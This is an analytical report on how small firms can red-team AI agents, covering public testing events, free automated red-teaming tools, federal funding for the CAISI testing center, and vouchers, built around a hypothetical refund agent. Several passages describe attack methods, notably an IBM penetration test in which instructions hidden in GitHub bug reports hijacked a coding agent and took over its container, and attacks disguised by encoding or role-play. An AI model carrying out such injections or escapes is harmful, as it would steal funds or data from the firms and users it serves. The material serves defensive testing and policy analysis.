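The results are also hard to reproduce, because people improvise and a model's answers vary. Repeatability does not matter when testers are looking for new weaknesses, as NVIDIA argues on its developer blog, but a firm that has changed its code needs to know whether the change worked. Organizers should save every successful dialogue so that the firm can rerun it several times. This would take little extra work, because the online platform already recorded sessions.

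A more serious worry is that nobody repairs what the testers find. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer et al., 2024) found that past exercises led to different outcomes, such as reports, disclosure or repairs. The unpublished Arlington report does little to ease that worry. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, which draws on 26 interviews and visits to three public events, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that the public can test only systems that developers have already built and has no say in their design.

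This is less of a problem for small firms. The refund firm, for example, could rewrite its payment function in a day or two. A government organizer could also make repairs a condition of entry. Each firm might have 60 days to report which findings it had fixed, passed to its model supplier or decided to accept.

Singh and colleagues also ask whether the public in these exercises is "a resource being used". Neither Axios' article on the recruitment nor the participants' blogs mention pay, whereas Gray Swan and its partners divided $171,800 among 161 winners of a separate competition, an average of about $1,070 each. Still, the humanities scholar enjoyed the work and met staff from NIST, CISA and the White House, and Singh and colleagues accept that the events help educate the public. Unpaid work is easier to defend for a ten-person firm than for Meta, but it is hard to defend for either if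 the findings stay secret, because the public then gets almost nothing.

### Permission to attack

Outside testers also need legal permission. Breaking a model's safeguards can violate its supplier's terms of use, and attacking a company's computers without authorization can be a federal crime. For their study, Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to test closed models, received no reply, and left those models out. They tested one closed model that they were authorized to use, and otherwise only models whose licenses allow such attacks. Four of the researchers work at Google, so an unknown volunteer would presumably be even less likely to get permission.

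One remedy is a safe harbor, in which companies promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. Longpre and co-authors proposed one for AI in a 2024 paper, which Kennedy and colleagues cite.

An official exercise avoids part of the problem because developers volunteer their products. But a small firm can give permission only for what it controls. If 50 volunteers attack the refund agent, they also attack the rented model behind it, and the supplier's automatic systems might suspend the firm's account for abuse. It would be far simpler for the government to get written permission from the few large suppliers once, for all the products in an exercise, than for every small firm to ask its supplier for an exemption.

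### Testers and hours per product

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many products an exercise could serve. If the 30 finalists in Arlington each worked two eight-hour days, they spent 480 hours testing four products, or an average of 120 hours per product. With 40 people, the average would be 160 hours. These estimates imply one finding for every 3.5 to 4.5 hours of testing.

The online stage probably involved less testing per application. If all 457 people who enrolled had held one 15-minute dialogue for each of the three tasks, they would have spent about 340 hours on seven applications, or 49 hours per application. Some did more (one participant went through every task twice), but others presumably signed up and never started.

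| Testing 1,000 small products | Hours per product | Testers needed for two days |
|---|---|---|
| As thoroughly as in Arlington | 120 | 7,500 |
| A brief check | 10 | 625 |

Repeating the Arlington exercise for 1,000 products would take 250 events of the same size, which is unrealistic. A brief check of ten hours per product is more feasible, since it would need 625 people, not many more than enrolled online. At Arlington's rate, each check would find two or three problems. The rate might be higher because testers find the easiest problems first, or lower because Arlington's testers were the best of a large group and each new product takes time to learn.

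Even the brief check leaves out most of the other work, which includes building a safe copy of each product, connecting it to the testing platform and judging the results. Three dialogues from each of those 457 people would have made 1,371, but NIST's annotators labeled only 508 from the whole pilot.

A public exercise would help more small firms if volunteers attacked a few sample products that resemble many real ones. For example, the government could build a customer service agent with a refund tool, let 30 capable volunteers attack it for two days, and publish the weaknesses they found along with code that fixes them. A firm with a similar agent would still have to check its own product, but it would know which weaknesses to look for.

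## Free red-teaming tools and what smaller firms still lack

Software can attack a product thousands of times overnight, which volunteers cannot do. Several large organizations give such software away, and the refund firm could download any of seven well-known tools without a license fee.

### Inside an automated tool

Most automated red-teaming tools have the same four parts. An attack generator writes hostile messages, a connector sends them to the target, a judge decides which attacks succeeded, and a report sorts the results. Against the refund agent, one cycle might go like this:

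1. A tester types a goal, such as "obtain a refund larger than the order".
2. The generator takes a message from a stored list or has an AI model write one. It may then disguise the message by translating it, encoding it or wrapping it in a role-play.
3. The connector delivers the message to a test copy of the agent and records the reply.
4. The judge, often another AI model, scores the reply, for example between 0 and 1.
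5. If the score is low, the generator uses the reply to write a better message, and the cycle repeats until an attack works or the budget runs out.

An insecure product can pass red-teaming if the tool generates only weak attacks. The strongest attack generators are not available for download. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker, to harden its models against prompt injection, and has not released it because it is too effective.

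A firm can easily connect a red-teaming tool to the model it rents and leave out other parts of its product, such as the function that issues refunds. A test copy of the whole product needs invented customers and a fake payment link. A tester who forgets the fake link may send out real money.

The judge is probably the part most likely to mislead. If the agent replies "Your $900 refund is on its way" after the payment code has rejected the request, a judge that reads only the reply will record a theft that never happened. It makes a worse mistake when the agent refuses in its reply but has already made the payment, because it then misses a real theft.

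Testers can avoid some of these errors by planting text that a simple search can find. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2026) describes how Tencent's tool checks whether an agent will open web addresses it shouldn't. The tool asks the agent to fetch a page containing a secret word and records a success only if the word appears in the reply, so a text search replaces the judge's opinion. Yang and colleagues rate the evidence as weakest for unauthorized access, such as a request to see all users' orders, because the judge has to know which orders this user may see. The refund firm could solve this by giving each invented customer a unique address, so that a few lines of code can detect when one customer's address appears in an email to another.

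### "Weeks to hours"

Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) argue in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* that testers spend more time assembling attacks than running them, because existing tools require them to write code, set parameters and interpret raw output. Their company, Dreadnode, built an AI agent that does this work from plain English instructions. It can choose from more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways to disguise them and 130 scoring methods.

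They demonstrated it on Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The operator described the assessment in ordinary language and wrote no code. The agent pursued 68 goals, all concerning harmful content or bias, using three attack methods, with and without four types of disguise. It made 674 attacks in about three hours, using 7,727 attempts. The reported attack success rate was 85%.

The 85% rate is too high by the tool's own labels. The tool classed 401 attacks (59.5%) as full successes, 20 as partial successes and 253 as refusals. The 85% matches 573 "findings" out of 674 attacks, and findings include everything with a score of at least 0.3. Only 421 attacks succeeded even partially, so if each finding corresponds to one attack, at least 152 findings were refusals. The tool rated the same number of findings as low severity.

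One model, Kimi K2, both wrote and judged the attacks. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges can report false successes and exaggerate severity, and their software lets a person correct the labels. Each business also has to interpret the scores for itself. A job advertisement with gendered wording received the same top score as a complete ransomware program, although the tool gave the advertisement a lower severity label.

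Dheekonda and colleagues based the "weeks" in their paper's title on experience and did not time human experts on the same task. They say a comprehensive assessment would take days. They also cite an earlier analysis that two of them co-wrote, which covered 214,271 attack attempts on 30 challenges. In that analysis, automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%.

A tool that someone without programming skills can operate in plain English would be a real gain for a small firm, even if it saves less time than the title suggests. But the demonstration was an attack on a bare model, and the refund firm would still have to build a test copy of its product.

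### Seven free tools

Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) collected the table's figures on November 9, except those for Dioptra, which it does not cover. Stars are users' bookmarks of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They are a rough sign of interest and do not measure how many people use a tool.

| Tool | Maker | Main purpose | GitHub stars | Latest release |
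|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Testing and attacking AI applications | 26,998 | October 25, 2026 |
| garak | NVIDIA | Scanning a model for known weaknesses | 9,967 | October 16, 2026 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Tencent | Attacking agents and scanning the software around them | 7,447 | November 5, 2026 |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Scripting attacks that last several turns | 4,777 | September 4, 2026 |
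| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | Evaluating models and agents | 3,209 | November 7, 2026 |
| AgentDojo | ETH Zurich | Benchmarking agent hijacking | 1,008 | October 27, 2025 |
| Dioptra | NIST | Running and tracking tests of machine-learning models | Not listed | Version 1.1.0 |

NVIDIA's *garak* page says the tool aims to lift the "LLM security poverty line". Its probes send attacks, and its detectors look for signs of failure in the replies. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* compares it to nmap, which network engineers use to find open network ports on a computer system. The refund firm would learn a good deal about its rented model from a scan.

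Microsoft's AI red team wrote PyRIT for people who can program. It runs attacks over several turns, handles text, images, audio and video, and offers several ways to score replies. According to Dheekonda and colleagues, users have to know which attacks suit which target and how to combine techniques for disguising prompts. Dheekonda helped write PyRIT, so the criticism is well informed, though it now comes from a competitor.

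Promptfoo is probably the easiest for an ordinary developer to adopt. The user lists test cases in a configuration file, and the tool can run them automatically whenever someone changes the product's code. Promptfoo works with models from many suppliers. The free edition covers 10,000 probes a month, according to Agent Security Index.

AI-Infra-Guard's attacks are the closest to the refund firm's worries, covering leaked data, misused tools, indirect prompt injection and unauthorized access. The tool first queries the agent about its abilities, tries at most one light probe against abilities the agent lacks, and stops testing for a weakness once it has confirmed one. It also checks more than 75 kinds of AI software for known vulnerabilities, using about 1,400 rules.

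But the tool attacks agents only through conversation. To test indirect injection, Yang and colleagues put a document with a hidden instruction into a chat message. This test would miss any fault in how the refund firm's code handles real email. Agent Security Index also warns users not to expose the tool's web interface to the internet, because it has no authentication. A firm that exposed it could create a new vulnerability.

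AgentDojo, the benchmark CAISI used in its hijacking experiment, had gone more than a year without a release when Agent Security Index checked.

None of the seven includes the refund firm's own rules, such as which card may receive a payment. More general advice will not fill that gap, since plenty already exists. For example, the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, published in October 2026 by the software security nonprofit OWASP, covers eight phases from planning to repair.

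### Dioptra and Inspect

Two of the tools come from governments. NIST began developing Dioptra in the open in 2022 and released a full version on July 26, 2024, according to SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*. The British institute released Inspect in May 2024.

Inspect seems to be more widely used than Dioptra. It ranks sixth by star count among the ten open-source tools in Agent Security Index's comparison, which doesn't include Dioptra. This is weak evidence, because one website's choice of tools doesn't measure how many people use them.

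NIST built Dioptra to make experiments reproducible and easy to track, according to NIST's *Why Dioptra*. The installation steps on NIST's *Dioptra* page require several software containers, including some for PyTorch and TensorFlow, the standard programs for building and running machine-learning models. This setup suits a laboratory with its own model files. Huang, a reporter for BTW, wrote after the 2024 release that Dioptra worked only with locally hosted models. If that is still true, the refund firm cannot use it on the model it rents. The *Dioptra* page also lists access controls as "coming soon".

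Inspect was built for language models from the start, with support for tools, long conversations and AI judges. UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* says that Inspect powers many of the institute's own tests of leading models. The institute, which makes Inspect, therefore has a strong reason to keep it working. UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026) dates from May 20. By November 7 the version number had reached 0.3.288, an average of one new version every two or three days if the institute released them all.

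Neither government designed its tool mainly for small firms. ADMIN Magazine's *NIST Releases Open Source Tool for Assessing Risk of AI Models* quotes NIST's announcement, which mentioned small firms, but as organizations that might check AI developers' claims about their systems. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute launches evaluations platform* reports that, at Inspect's launch, the British institute's chair named safety institutes, research organizations and academia as the intended users. If the US government wants a tool to last, it should probably support one that its own testers use every week.

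### Weaknesses outside the model

A scanner that reads a model's replies can miss the most damaging faults in a product. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests their IBM team ran on proprietary agents in 2025.

The first agent read bug reports on GitHub and proposed fixes. Anyone who could file a report could hide instructions in it, using formatting that GitHub displays as blank space. A developer would see an ordinary report and tag it for the agent, which read the raw text and could follow the hidden instructions. The agent was supposed to run only approved commands, but two of those commands can launch other programs. Its developers had blocked one option that does this and overlooked a similar one. The testers used the overlooked option to take over the agent's container, from which they could reach stored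 copies of other projects' code.

The second product let users build their own agents with tools that ran any Python code. The containers allowed unrestricted outgoing connections, held internal certificates and kept data between sessions, so one user might have read another's files.

The developers had taken the wrong precautions. The first team treated the tag on a bug report as consent to anything the agent then did. It also relied on the company's existing monitoring, which raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

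Eykholt and colleagues conclude that researchers should do more than demand secure development and should supply ready-made protection, such as hardened sandboxes that developers can add with a simple call. A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. Their argument is a good one for agents that run code, because a sandbox protects even developers who have never heard of prompt injection. But the evidence is indirect, because the team studied two products, with access to the first one's source code, and did not test a ready-made sandbox.

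Their review of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, shows how ready-made protection can fail. OpenClaw offers sandboxes, but its main session runs outside one by default, so the default settings may matter more than the quality of the sandbox. Its many overlapping permission settings also make mistakes likely.

For the refund agent, which runs no code of its own, the equivalent would be a ready-made refund function with built-in limits on which card can be refunded and for how much. A scan of the model would not reveal that the firm lacks such a function.

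### Obstacles inside the firm

Free tools help only if someone runs them and acts on the results. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who do red teaming or work closely with it. Of the 15 in the main study, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on them, complaining that the tools were inaccurate or did not fit their needs. One tester did use ChatGPT to turn a single piece of misinformation into many variants, and the team adopted the method. Another said that people still had to judge harmful content. This fits Dreadnode's figures, in which generating attacks was easier than scoring them.

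Managers were another obstacle. Testing usually began after developers had finished the software, when repairs were expensive and unwelcome. One tester's boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. Another team found a way to pause the sensors used by a weather-prediction system, and the team's leaders ordered it to stop attacking. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers.

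External rules sometimes narrowed the testing. One expert described prompting a government chatbot to see whether it would repeat any of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would notice only the worst.

The study is a poor guide to how common these problems are in the United States. The sample was small and entirely Chinese, more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience, and five were university researchers. The interviews also predate the current versions of the tools. The claim that smaller firms give red teaming a low priority is based largely on one person's remarks.

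In a firm of ten people, testing could conflict with deadlines because the owner who hears about a flaw may also have promised a customer a launch date. The firm could decide before the test which results would delay the launch. For example, it might delay if the test finds even one leaked address.

### A testing budget for the refund firm

Suppose the firm prepares 500 test cases and runs each one 25 times, for 12,500 runs in all. If each run costs $0.05, including the attacker's and judge's use of AI models, the bill is $625. The price is an assumption, and attacks that revise themselves over several turns would cost more. (Dreadnode's agent needed about 11 attempts per attack.)

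The firm also needs somebody to examine the results. Suppose 1% of the runs, or 125, succeed, and the judge catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 2% of the 12,375 failed attacks. It will then flag 360 runs, of which about 248, or more than two-thirds, are false alarms, because failed attacks are so much more common than successful ones.

The other figures in the table are also invented, including a staff cost of $60 an hour.

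| Task | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running the attacks | 12,500 runs at $0.05 | $625 |
| Building a test copy with fake customers and payments | 30 hours | $1,800 |
| Reading flagged runs | 360 runs, 3 minutes each | $1,080 |
| Repairing what turns up | 5 faults, 8 hours each | $2,400 |
| Total | | $5,905 |

Under these assumptions, staff time makes up 89% of the cost, so a free license would save the firm much less than a ready-made test copy or a more reliable judge would. For example, if the payment log and planted addresses were enough to decide every case, there would be no false alarms. Staff would read only the 125 real successes, which would take about six hours instead of 18.

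Stopping each case after its first success, as AI-Infra-Guard does, would save the most money on the least secure products. A case that succeeds half the time would need about two runs instead of 25, but one that never succeeds would still need all 25. The firm would also need to rerun the tests after its repairs, which would cost about another $625.

If Promptfoo counts each run as a probe, 12,500 runs would exceed the free monthly allowance. The firm could spread them over two months or cut the repetitions to 20. Few commercial services publish prices. Of the six in Agent Security Index's comparison, only Enkrypt AI does, and its paid plans start at $149 a month, or $1,788 a year. A subscription could be worth the price if it saved the firm 30 hours of work, but the firm would still have to fix the refund function.

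### When a model supplier owns the test

On March 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo and would build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for business agents. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool and 130,000 were active each month. They promised to keep it open source and keep supporting models from many suppliers.

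OpenAI has kept its promise about the license so far, and the free version still receives updates. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* called that promise the "line to watch". But even under the same license, the free version could fall behind if OpenAI reserved the best attacks for paying customers or was slow to support a rival's new model. OpenAI's *Red teaming* page already directs developers to Promptfoo for open-source testing and offers a managed service to enterprise customers.

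A supplier also benefits if tests attribute faults in the model to the customer's instructions. There is no sign that Promptfoo does this, but a firm without a security specialist would struggle to notice if it did. Switching to a popular tool from NVIDIA, Microsoft or Tencent does not fully remove the conflict of interest, because those companies also have AI businesses.

Promptfoo's license lets anyone copy the released code and keep developing it. This is useful protection, but volunteers would struggle to replace the company, which had 23 people at the time of the sale.

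### What the government could supply

Building another general tool is the government's weakest option. NIST has already tried this with Dioptra, and small firms can now choose among several free, actively developed tools.

Money to maintain existing tools would accomplish more, if it went to the right ones. NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI can afford to maintain their own software. AgentDojo, a university project with few recent updates, has a stronger case for funding, and CAISI already maintains its own version of AgentDojo's test set. A modest program could also prepare to take over an important tool if its owner abandoned it.

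A hosted test service could use secret attacks and employ people to check the judge's decisions, which no free download can do. But each firm would have to connect a safe copy of its product, as NIST required in its ARIA pilot, and wait its turn. The service would also need permission from the model suppliers. Such a service makes more sense for agents that could do serious harm than for every shopping assistant.

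Test cases for particular sectors look like the best value for most small firms. A kit for customer service agents could contain invented customers with unique addresses, a fake payment system, and a list of attack goals with code that checks whether each was achieved. The government could publish the checks and goals that will stay relevant, such as "pay a card that did not make the purchase", and let each firm generate the wording of the attacks with the tool it prefers.

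Such a kit would reduce two of the largest items in the budget above, the test copy and the reading of flagged runs. It could also include a safe refund function, in line with Eykholt and colleagues' argument for ready-made protection. If the government published the kit in plain files that any tool can read, a firm could stop using Promptfoo without rewriting its tests.

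## Federal money: the testing center's budget and ways to fund smaller developers

A test kit for customer service agents and a hosted testing service would each cost the government money. CAISI is the obvious agency to run either, but its budget is small. For fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30, Congress directed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement. According to the explanatory statement that Federal Budget IQ quotes, "up to" $10 million of this was for CAISI, which left NIST free to spend less on the center.

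### What Congress may give CAISI

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has proposed doubling the figure. His AI Security and Innovation Act would write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorization only permits spending; Congress provides the money in separate appropriations laws and can provide less than it authorized.

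The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 on June 25, 2026. Obernolte called his bill's $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to authorize $100 million a year, but withdrew it. He conceded that nobody could yet say how much the center needed, and expected a better estimate by the time the bill was ready for the House floor. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million but did not want the number to endanger the bill. By early August the bill had gone no further, according to Modern Action, a website that explains legislation. A broader AI bill that Obernolte is co-sponsoring would also write CAISI into law. Cybersecurity Dive reports that this bill would have CAISI certify the outside auditors of large AI developers, which would add to the center's work.

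The administration wants a larger increase than the Obernolte bill would authorize. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the request for fiscal 2027 at $28 million, up from $11 million. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, gives $27 million, apparently because it leaves out $947,000 of routine adjustments. About $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating American and foreign AI systems, including their threats to national security. Another $5 million would pay for studying the most advanced models and publishing evaluations of them. Neither item is for small firms, though they might benefit indirectly.

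CAISI is two months into fiscal 2027, but Congress has not yet decided its final budget. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) reported its bill in May. According to Gates and Szakal's figures, the bill would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, which is $118.5 million less than in fiscal 2026 and slightly less than the administration requested. A big increase for CAISI would therefore mean deeper cuts to other NIST research. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on November 12, and its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the fields of NIST research that the committee supports. A stopgap law is funding the government until December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

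### Whose products the center would test

The Obernolte bill would give the center plenty of work besides helping small firms. Under the text in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the center would:

- evaluate and improve defenses against prompt injection, data leaks, tampering and other attacks
- test systems, by voluntary agreement with their developers, for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons
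- evaluate systems from foreign adversaries and compare their abilities with those of American ones
- help NIST write voluntary standards for testing and security

Members also added standards for AI agents and the study of AI systems that do AI research, according to the House Science Committee's record of the June meeting. The agent standards could help the refund firm a lot, depending on whom NIST writes them for.

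The testing agreements are only for "covered entities", meaning organizations that have shown they can develop or evaluate a "covered" AI system. The center would have 180 days to define covered systems based on their implications for national or economic security. A refund agent would almost certainly not qualify. The center would also study what keeps covered entities from adopting voluntary standards, although a study of small firms would be more useful here. The bill only asks the center to seek small businesses' views as its director sees fit.

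The director could still choose to evaluate a refund agent, because the bill allows evaluations of any AI system the director considers relevant. But the agent's developer would have less protection than a large laboratory. The center could not publish information from a covered entity without its consent, and no American government body could use that information to regulate the company. The bill doesn't give other firms these protections, and it lets the director publish evaluations. The refund agent's developer would have to rely on general trade secret laws or negotiate its own agreement. If Congress wants CAISI to test small firms' products, it should extend the same confidentiality to them, which would cost nothing.

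The bill also limits the center to 15 experts hired outside the usual federal rules on appointments and pay. Obernolte withdrew an amendment to lift this limit too. The center could hire other staff, but people who can break into AI agents are expensive to hire, and it would presumably assign the best of them to the most dangerous models.

### Shared computing, a flaw database and a search for grants

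On the same day, the committee approved a bill on a shared national AI research resource, which exists as a pilot and gives researchers access to computing power, data and models. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) would have the National Science Foundation (NSF) make the resource permanent if the agency judges the pilot a success. LegiScan's *US HB2385* lists no action after the June vote.

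The refund firm probably could not use the resource. A small business qualifies only if it has received funding from a federal executive agency, for example through the Small Business Innovation Research program. Even then, the person using the resource must be a researcher, educator or student, and its primary purpose must be research. NSF and the White House science office could admit other kinds of organization. Access would not help the firm much anyway, because most of its hypothetical testing budget went to staff time, not computing. The resource would be more useful to a university group or a small security company developing a better attack generator or judge.

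The bill on tracking AI flaws would help the refund firm more, though it contains no money for such firms. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) directs NIST to run a program for voluntary reports of AI flaws, with a national database. NIST could pay universities and research institutions to build it. The definition of a flaw requires neither intent to harm nor actual harm. If the refund firm noticed that its model follows instructions hidden in forwarded emails, it could report this before losing any money, and other firms that rent the model could find the report.

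Firms may not report flaws to such a database if the flaws embarrass them or their suppliers. A report on an unrepaired flaw also helps attackers, so under the bill, NIST would support norms on when to disclose. Entries would need to name the exact version of the model, or the refund firm could not tell whether they applied. The bill gives NIST up to three years to report to Congress on the program, so small firms can't count on having a finished database soon.

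One instruction in Executive Order 14409 sounds closer to direct funding. The White House budget office, CISA and the National Cyber Director had until July 2, 2026, to identify federal grant money for research and development on "AI vulnerability detection", according to the Congressional Research Service. The order relies on money Congress had already appropriated. "AI vulnerability detection" could mean finding weaknesses in AI systems or using AI to find weaknesses in ordinary software, and much of the order is about the latter. A company inventing a new testing tool might qualify for such a grant, but the refund firm would not, because it only needs someone to test its product.

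Other pending measures offer information instead of money. Congress Docket's *Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act* tracks a bill the House passed in February 2026, which directs NIST to develop or identify resources for small businesses that use AI. Law360's *Bipartisan Sens. Float Bill On Small Biz Cybersecurity Tools* describes a Senate bill that would require a government report listing the federal cybersecurity tools that small firms can already use. That report would be cheap and probably worthwhile, since a firm with no security specialist is unlikely to know about these tools.

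### Faster money for research

In a June 2025 memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon proposes several ways to get money to AI security researchers more quickly. One is a consortium of companies and universities led by NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Companies would contribute computing credits and access to their models. In return, publicly funded researchers would work on the companies' problems, and the companies would keep the commercial rights to the results. The consortium would use flexible contracts that avoid some of the usual administrative burden.

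NSF would also make fast grants for basic research. Where the goal is clear enough, the government could offer an advance market commitment, which is a promise to buy something if anyone develops it. A fellowship would support young researchers and recruit others for fixed terms to award the fast grants. The fellowship and the grants together would cost about $40 million a year, four times the most that CAISI could receive in fiscal 2026.

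Kraprayoon answers the likely objection that there is no money by suggesting that agencies redirect 5% to 10% of their existing AI research funds and that the fellowship start as a pilot costing $5 million to $10 million. This is feasible, but other AI research would lose the money, and the memo does not identify which research is worth less. Kraprayoon also responds to the worry that companies will not cooperate, arguing that they need better security to sell to regulated industries and large customers. That is a fair point about large developers, but the refund firm has no model or computing credits to contribute, and a consortium will tend to study its members' problems.

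The evidence for fast grants is also thin. Kraprayoon notes that more than 10% of projects in an earlier NSF program were tied to "transformative" results. That share may be excellent, but it is hard to judge without the share for ordinary grants, and people who study a program's successes can be generous about what counts as transformative.

The advance market commitment is the easiest of these ideas to adapt to small firms. The government could promise a fixed sum for a free judge that correctly decides, on hidden test cases, whether an attack on an AI agent worked. It would pay nothing if nobody succeeded. Such a judge could reduce false alarms, which were a large expense in the refund firm's testing budget.

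### Channels for paying for tests

Research grants are only one way to fund red teaming with public money. Funding methods differ in who chooses the tester and who learns the results.

| Channel | Who chooses the tester | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|
| Research grant | The funding agency, with expert reviewers | Everybody, if the researchers publish |
| Small-business innovation award | The firm, which mostly does the work itself | The firm and the agency |
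| Testing voucher | The firm, perhaps from an approved list | The firm, plus the government if it makes this a condition |
| Prize | Nobody, since anyone who meets the rules can enter | The organizer, who decides what to publish |
| Free test by a public laboratory | The laboratory, which uses its own staff | The firm and the laboratory |

Researchers funded by grants may study whatever journals will publish. A new attack on a famous model makes a better paper than the discovery that a small company's refund function accepts any card. Innovation awards pay for developing something new, and a routine security test is not new. The small company could describe its test as research, but it would then be spending its time on a grant application instead of fixing its code. A company that builds testing tools is a more natural recipient, though it might have paid for the work anyway.

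A voucher suits the refund firm better. The owner picks a tester, shows them the whole product and gets a report. But an owner without security knowledge cannot easily tell a thorough test from a well-presented automated scan, and a tester who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. A list of approved testers would help, although strict entry rules could exclude the two-person security companies that charge the least. Prices may also rise, because few testers will charge $15,000 if every voucher is worth $25,000. The government could make the firm pay a fifth of the bill, which would give the firm a reason to bargain. It could also hold back part of the tester's fee until the firm has fixed the problems and the tester has checked the fixes.

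Prizes work well when many people attack the same target, as in the Gray Swan competition. They would suit a public sample product but would work badly for 500 separate products, because contestants would choose the products where prizes were easiest to win and might ignore the dullest ones.

A public laboratory has no reason to please the firms it tests, and it can use attacks that it keeps secret. But its staff is limited, so most firms would have to wait, and a firm might hesitate to show its worst weaknesses to a government that could later regulate it. The laboratory would also have to decide whether firms may advertise that they took part. NIST's online pilot forbade such advertising.

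Singapore has tried something close to a voucher scheme. In 2025, its Global AI Assurance Pilot matched 17 organizations deploying generative AI applications with 16 specialist testers. A Singaporean government agency ran the pilot with the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit the agency had set up. The participants found that the risks worth testing depended heavily on what each product did, and that nobody had suitable test data ready. They also found that testers sometimes needed to examine a product's intermediate steps as well as its final answers, and that people needed to check the work of AI judges carefully.

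These lessons agree well with the American evidence on tools and tests. They are weaker evidence for subsidies, because they concern how to test and do not show that the products became harder to attack. The participants also included a large bank and a hospital, which have more staff to work with a tester than a ten-person firm. The matching may be the most useful part to copy, since introducing small firms to competent testers costs a government much less than paying for the tests.

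The federal government already funds practical help for small firms in another field, manufacturing. The Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership supports a national network of centers that help small and medium-sized manufacturers improve their production and technology. State governments, client fees and other nonfederal sources match the federal money. The partnership received $175 million in fiscal 2026, at least 17 times as much as CAISI. The administration has proposed ending it, while the House bill would keep its funding level, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The centers' staff know how to visit a small company, find out what it needs and get it to pay part of the cost. CAISI has little experience of this, though most of the centers' staff presumably know little about prompt injection.

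### What $20 million would buy

At $200 an hour, a $25,000 voucher would pay for 125 hours of an outside tester's time, close to the estimated 120 hours per product for the public exercise in Arlington. The table shows how many vouchers CAISI could fund under each budget if it spent the money on nothing else.

| Annual budget | Status | $25,000 vouchers |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Ceiling for fiscal 2026 | 400 |
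| $20 million | Authorization in the Obernolte bill | 800 |
| $28 million | Administration's request for fiscal 2027 | 1,120 |
| $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | 4,000 |

Nobody knows how many American firms would want a voucher. NIST's figures imply that about 6.3 million small businesses have employees. If one in a thousand of these sells a product built on an AI model (a guess), there are 6,300 possible applicants. At 800 vouchers a year, reaching each of them once would take almost eight years. By then the earliest tests would be badly out of date, because the firms would have changed models several times. The 800 figure also leaves out administrative costs. If those took 10% of the $20 million, 720 vouchers would remain.

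Spending the whole budget this way would be a mistake even if 800 tests were enough. CAISI would have to stop testing the leading models, where a single weakness can affect thousands of products, and would have no staff left to write standards for agents or study foreign models. Private companies are unlikely to replace the classified part of this work, but many of them can red-team a refund agent.

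A 5% share is easier to defend. On a $20 million budget, it would provide $1 million, enough for 40 vouchers or for a small team to build and maintain test kits. In the invented budget above, the refund firm spent $1,800 building a safe copy of its product. If the kits saved each firm that much, they would cover their $1 million cost once about 556 firms had used them. If only 50 firms downloaded them, vouchers would be the better purchase. Kits still seem the better option to fund first, with vouchers kept for unusual products that no kit fits.

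CAISI could also use a small voucher program to find out whether paying for tests works. It might accept 80 suitable applicants and choose 40 of them by lottery to receive vouchers. Six months later, testers would run the same new attacks against all 80 products. If the attacks extracted a customer's address from 60% of the products without vouchers and 30% of those with them, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. With groups of this size, a fall from 60% to 50% would be too small to interpret. CAISI should also ask the 40 firms that lost the lottery whether they bought a test anyway, because those that did would not have needed the subsidy.

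## Checklists and technical monitoring

A red-teaming test shows only how a product behaves on the day of the test, whoever pays for it. A week later the refund firm may edit its agent's standing instructions, or its supplier may update the model without telling anyone. Until the next test, the firm, its customers and its insurer need some other reason to believe that the agent is still safe.

With a checklist, someone documents that listed controls are in place. For the refund agent, the checklist might record that the refund function has a cap, that each database lookup covers one customer, and that a named employee reviewed both controls in October. With technical monitoring, software automatically and repeatedly measures what the running system does.

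### Forty refunds in one night

Suppose the agent usually issues about 12 refunds overnight, and last night it issued 40. The checklist cannot reveal this, because the employee did review the permissions in October and the entry is still true. A program that counts refunds would flag the increase before morning. But it would not detect that the agent's password gives access to every customer's record, because there is nothing unusual to count until somebody abuses the password. A person working through a list could find that problem in ten minutes.

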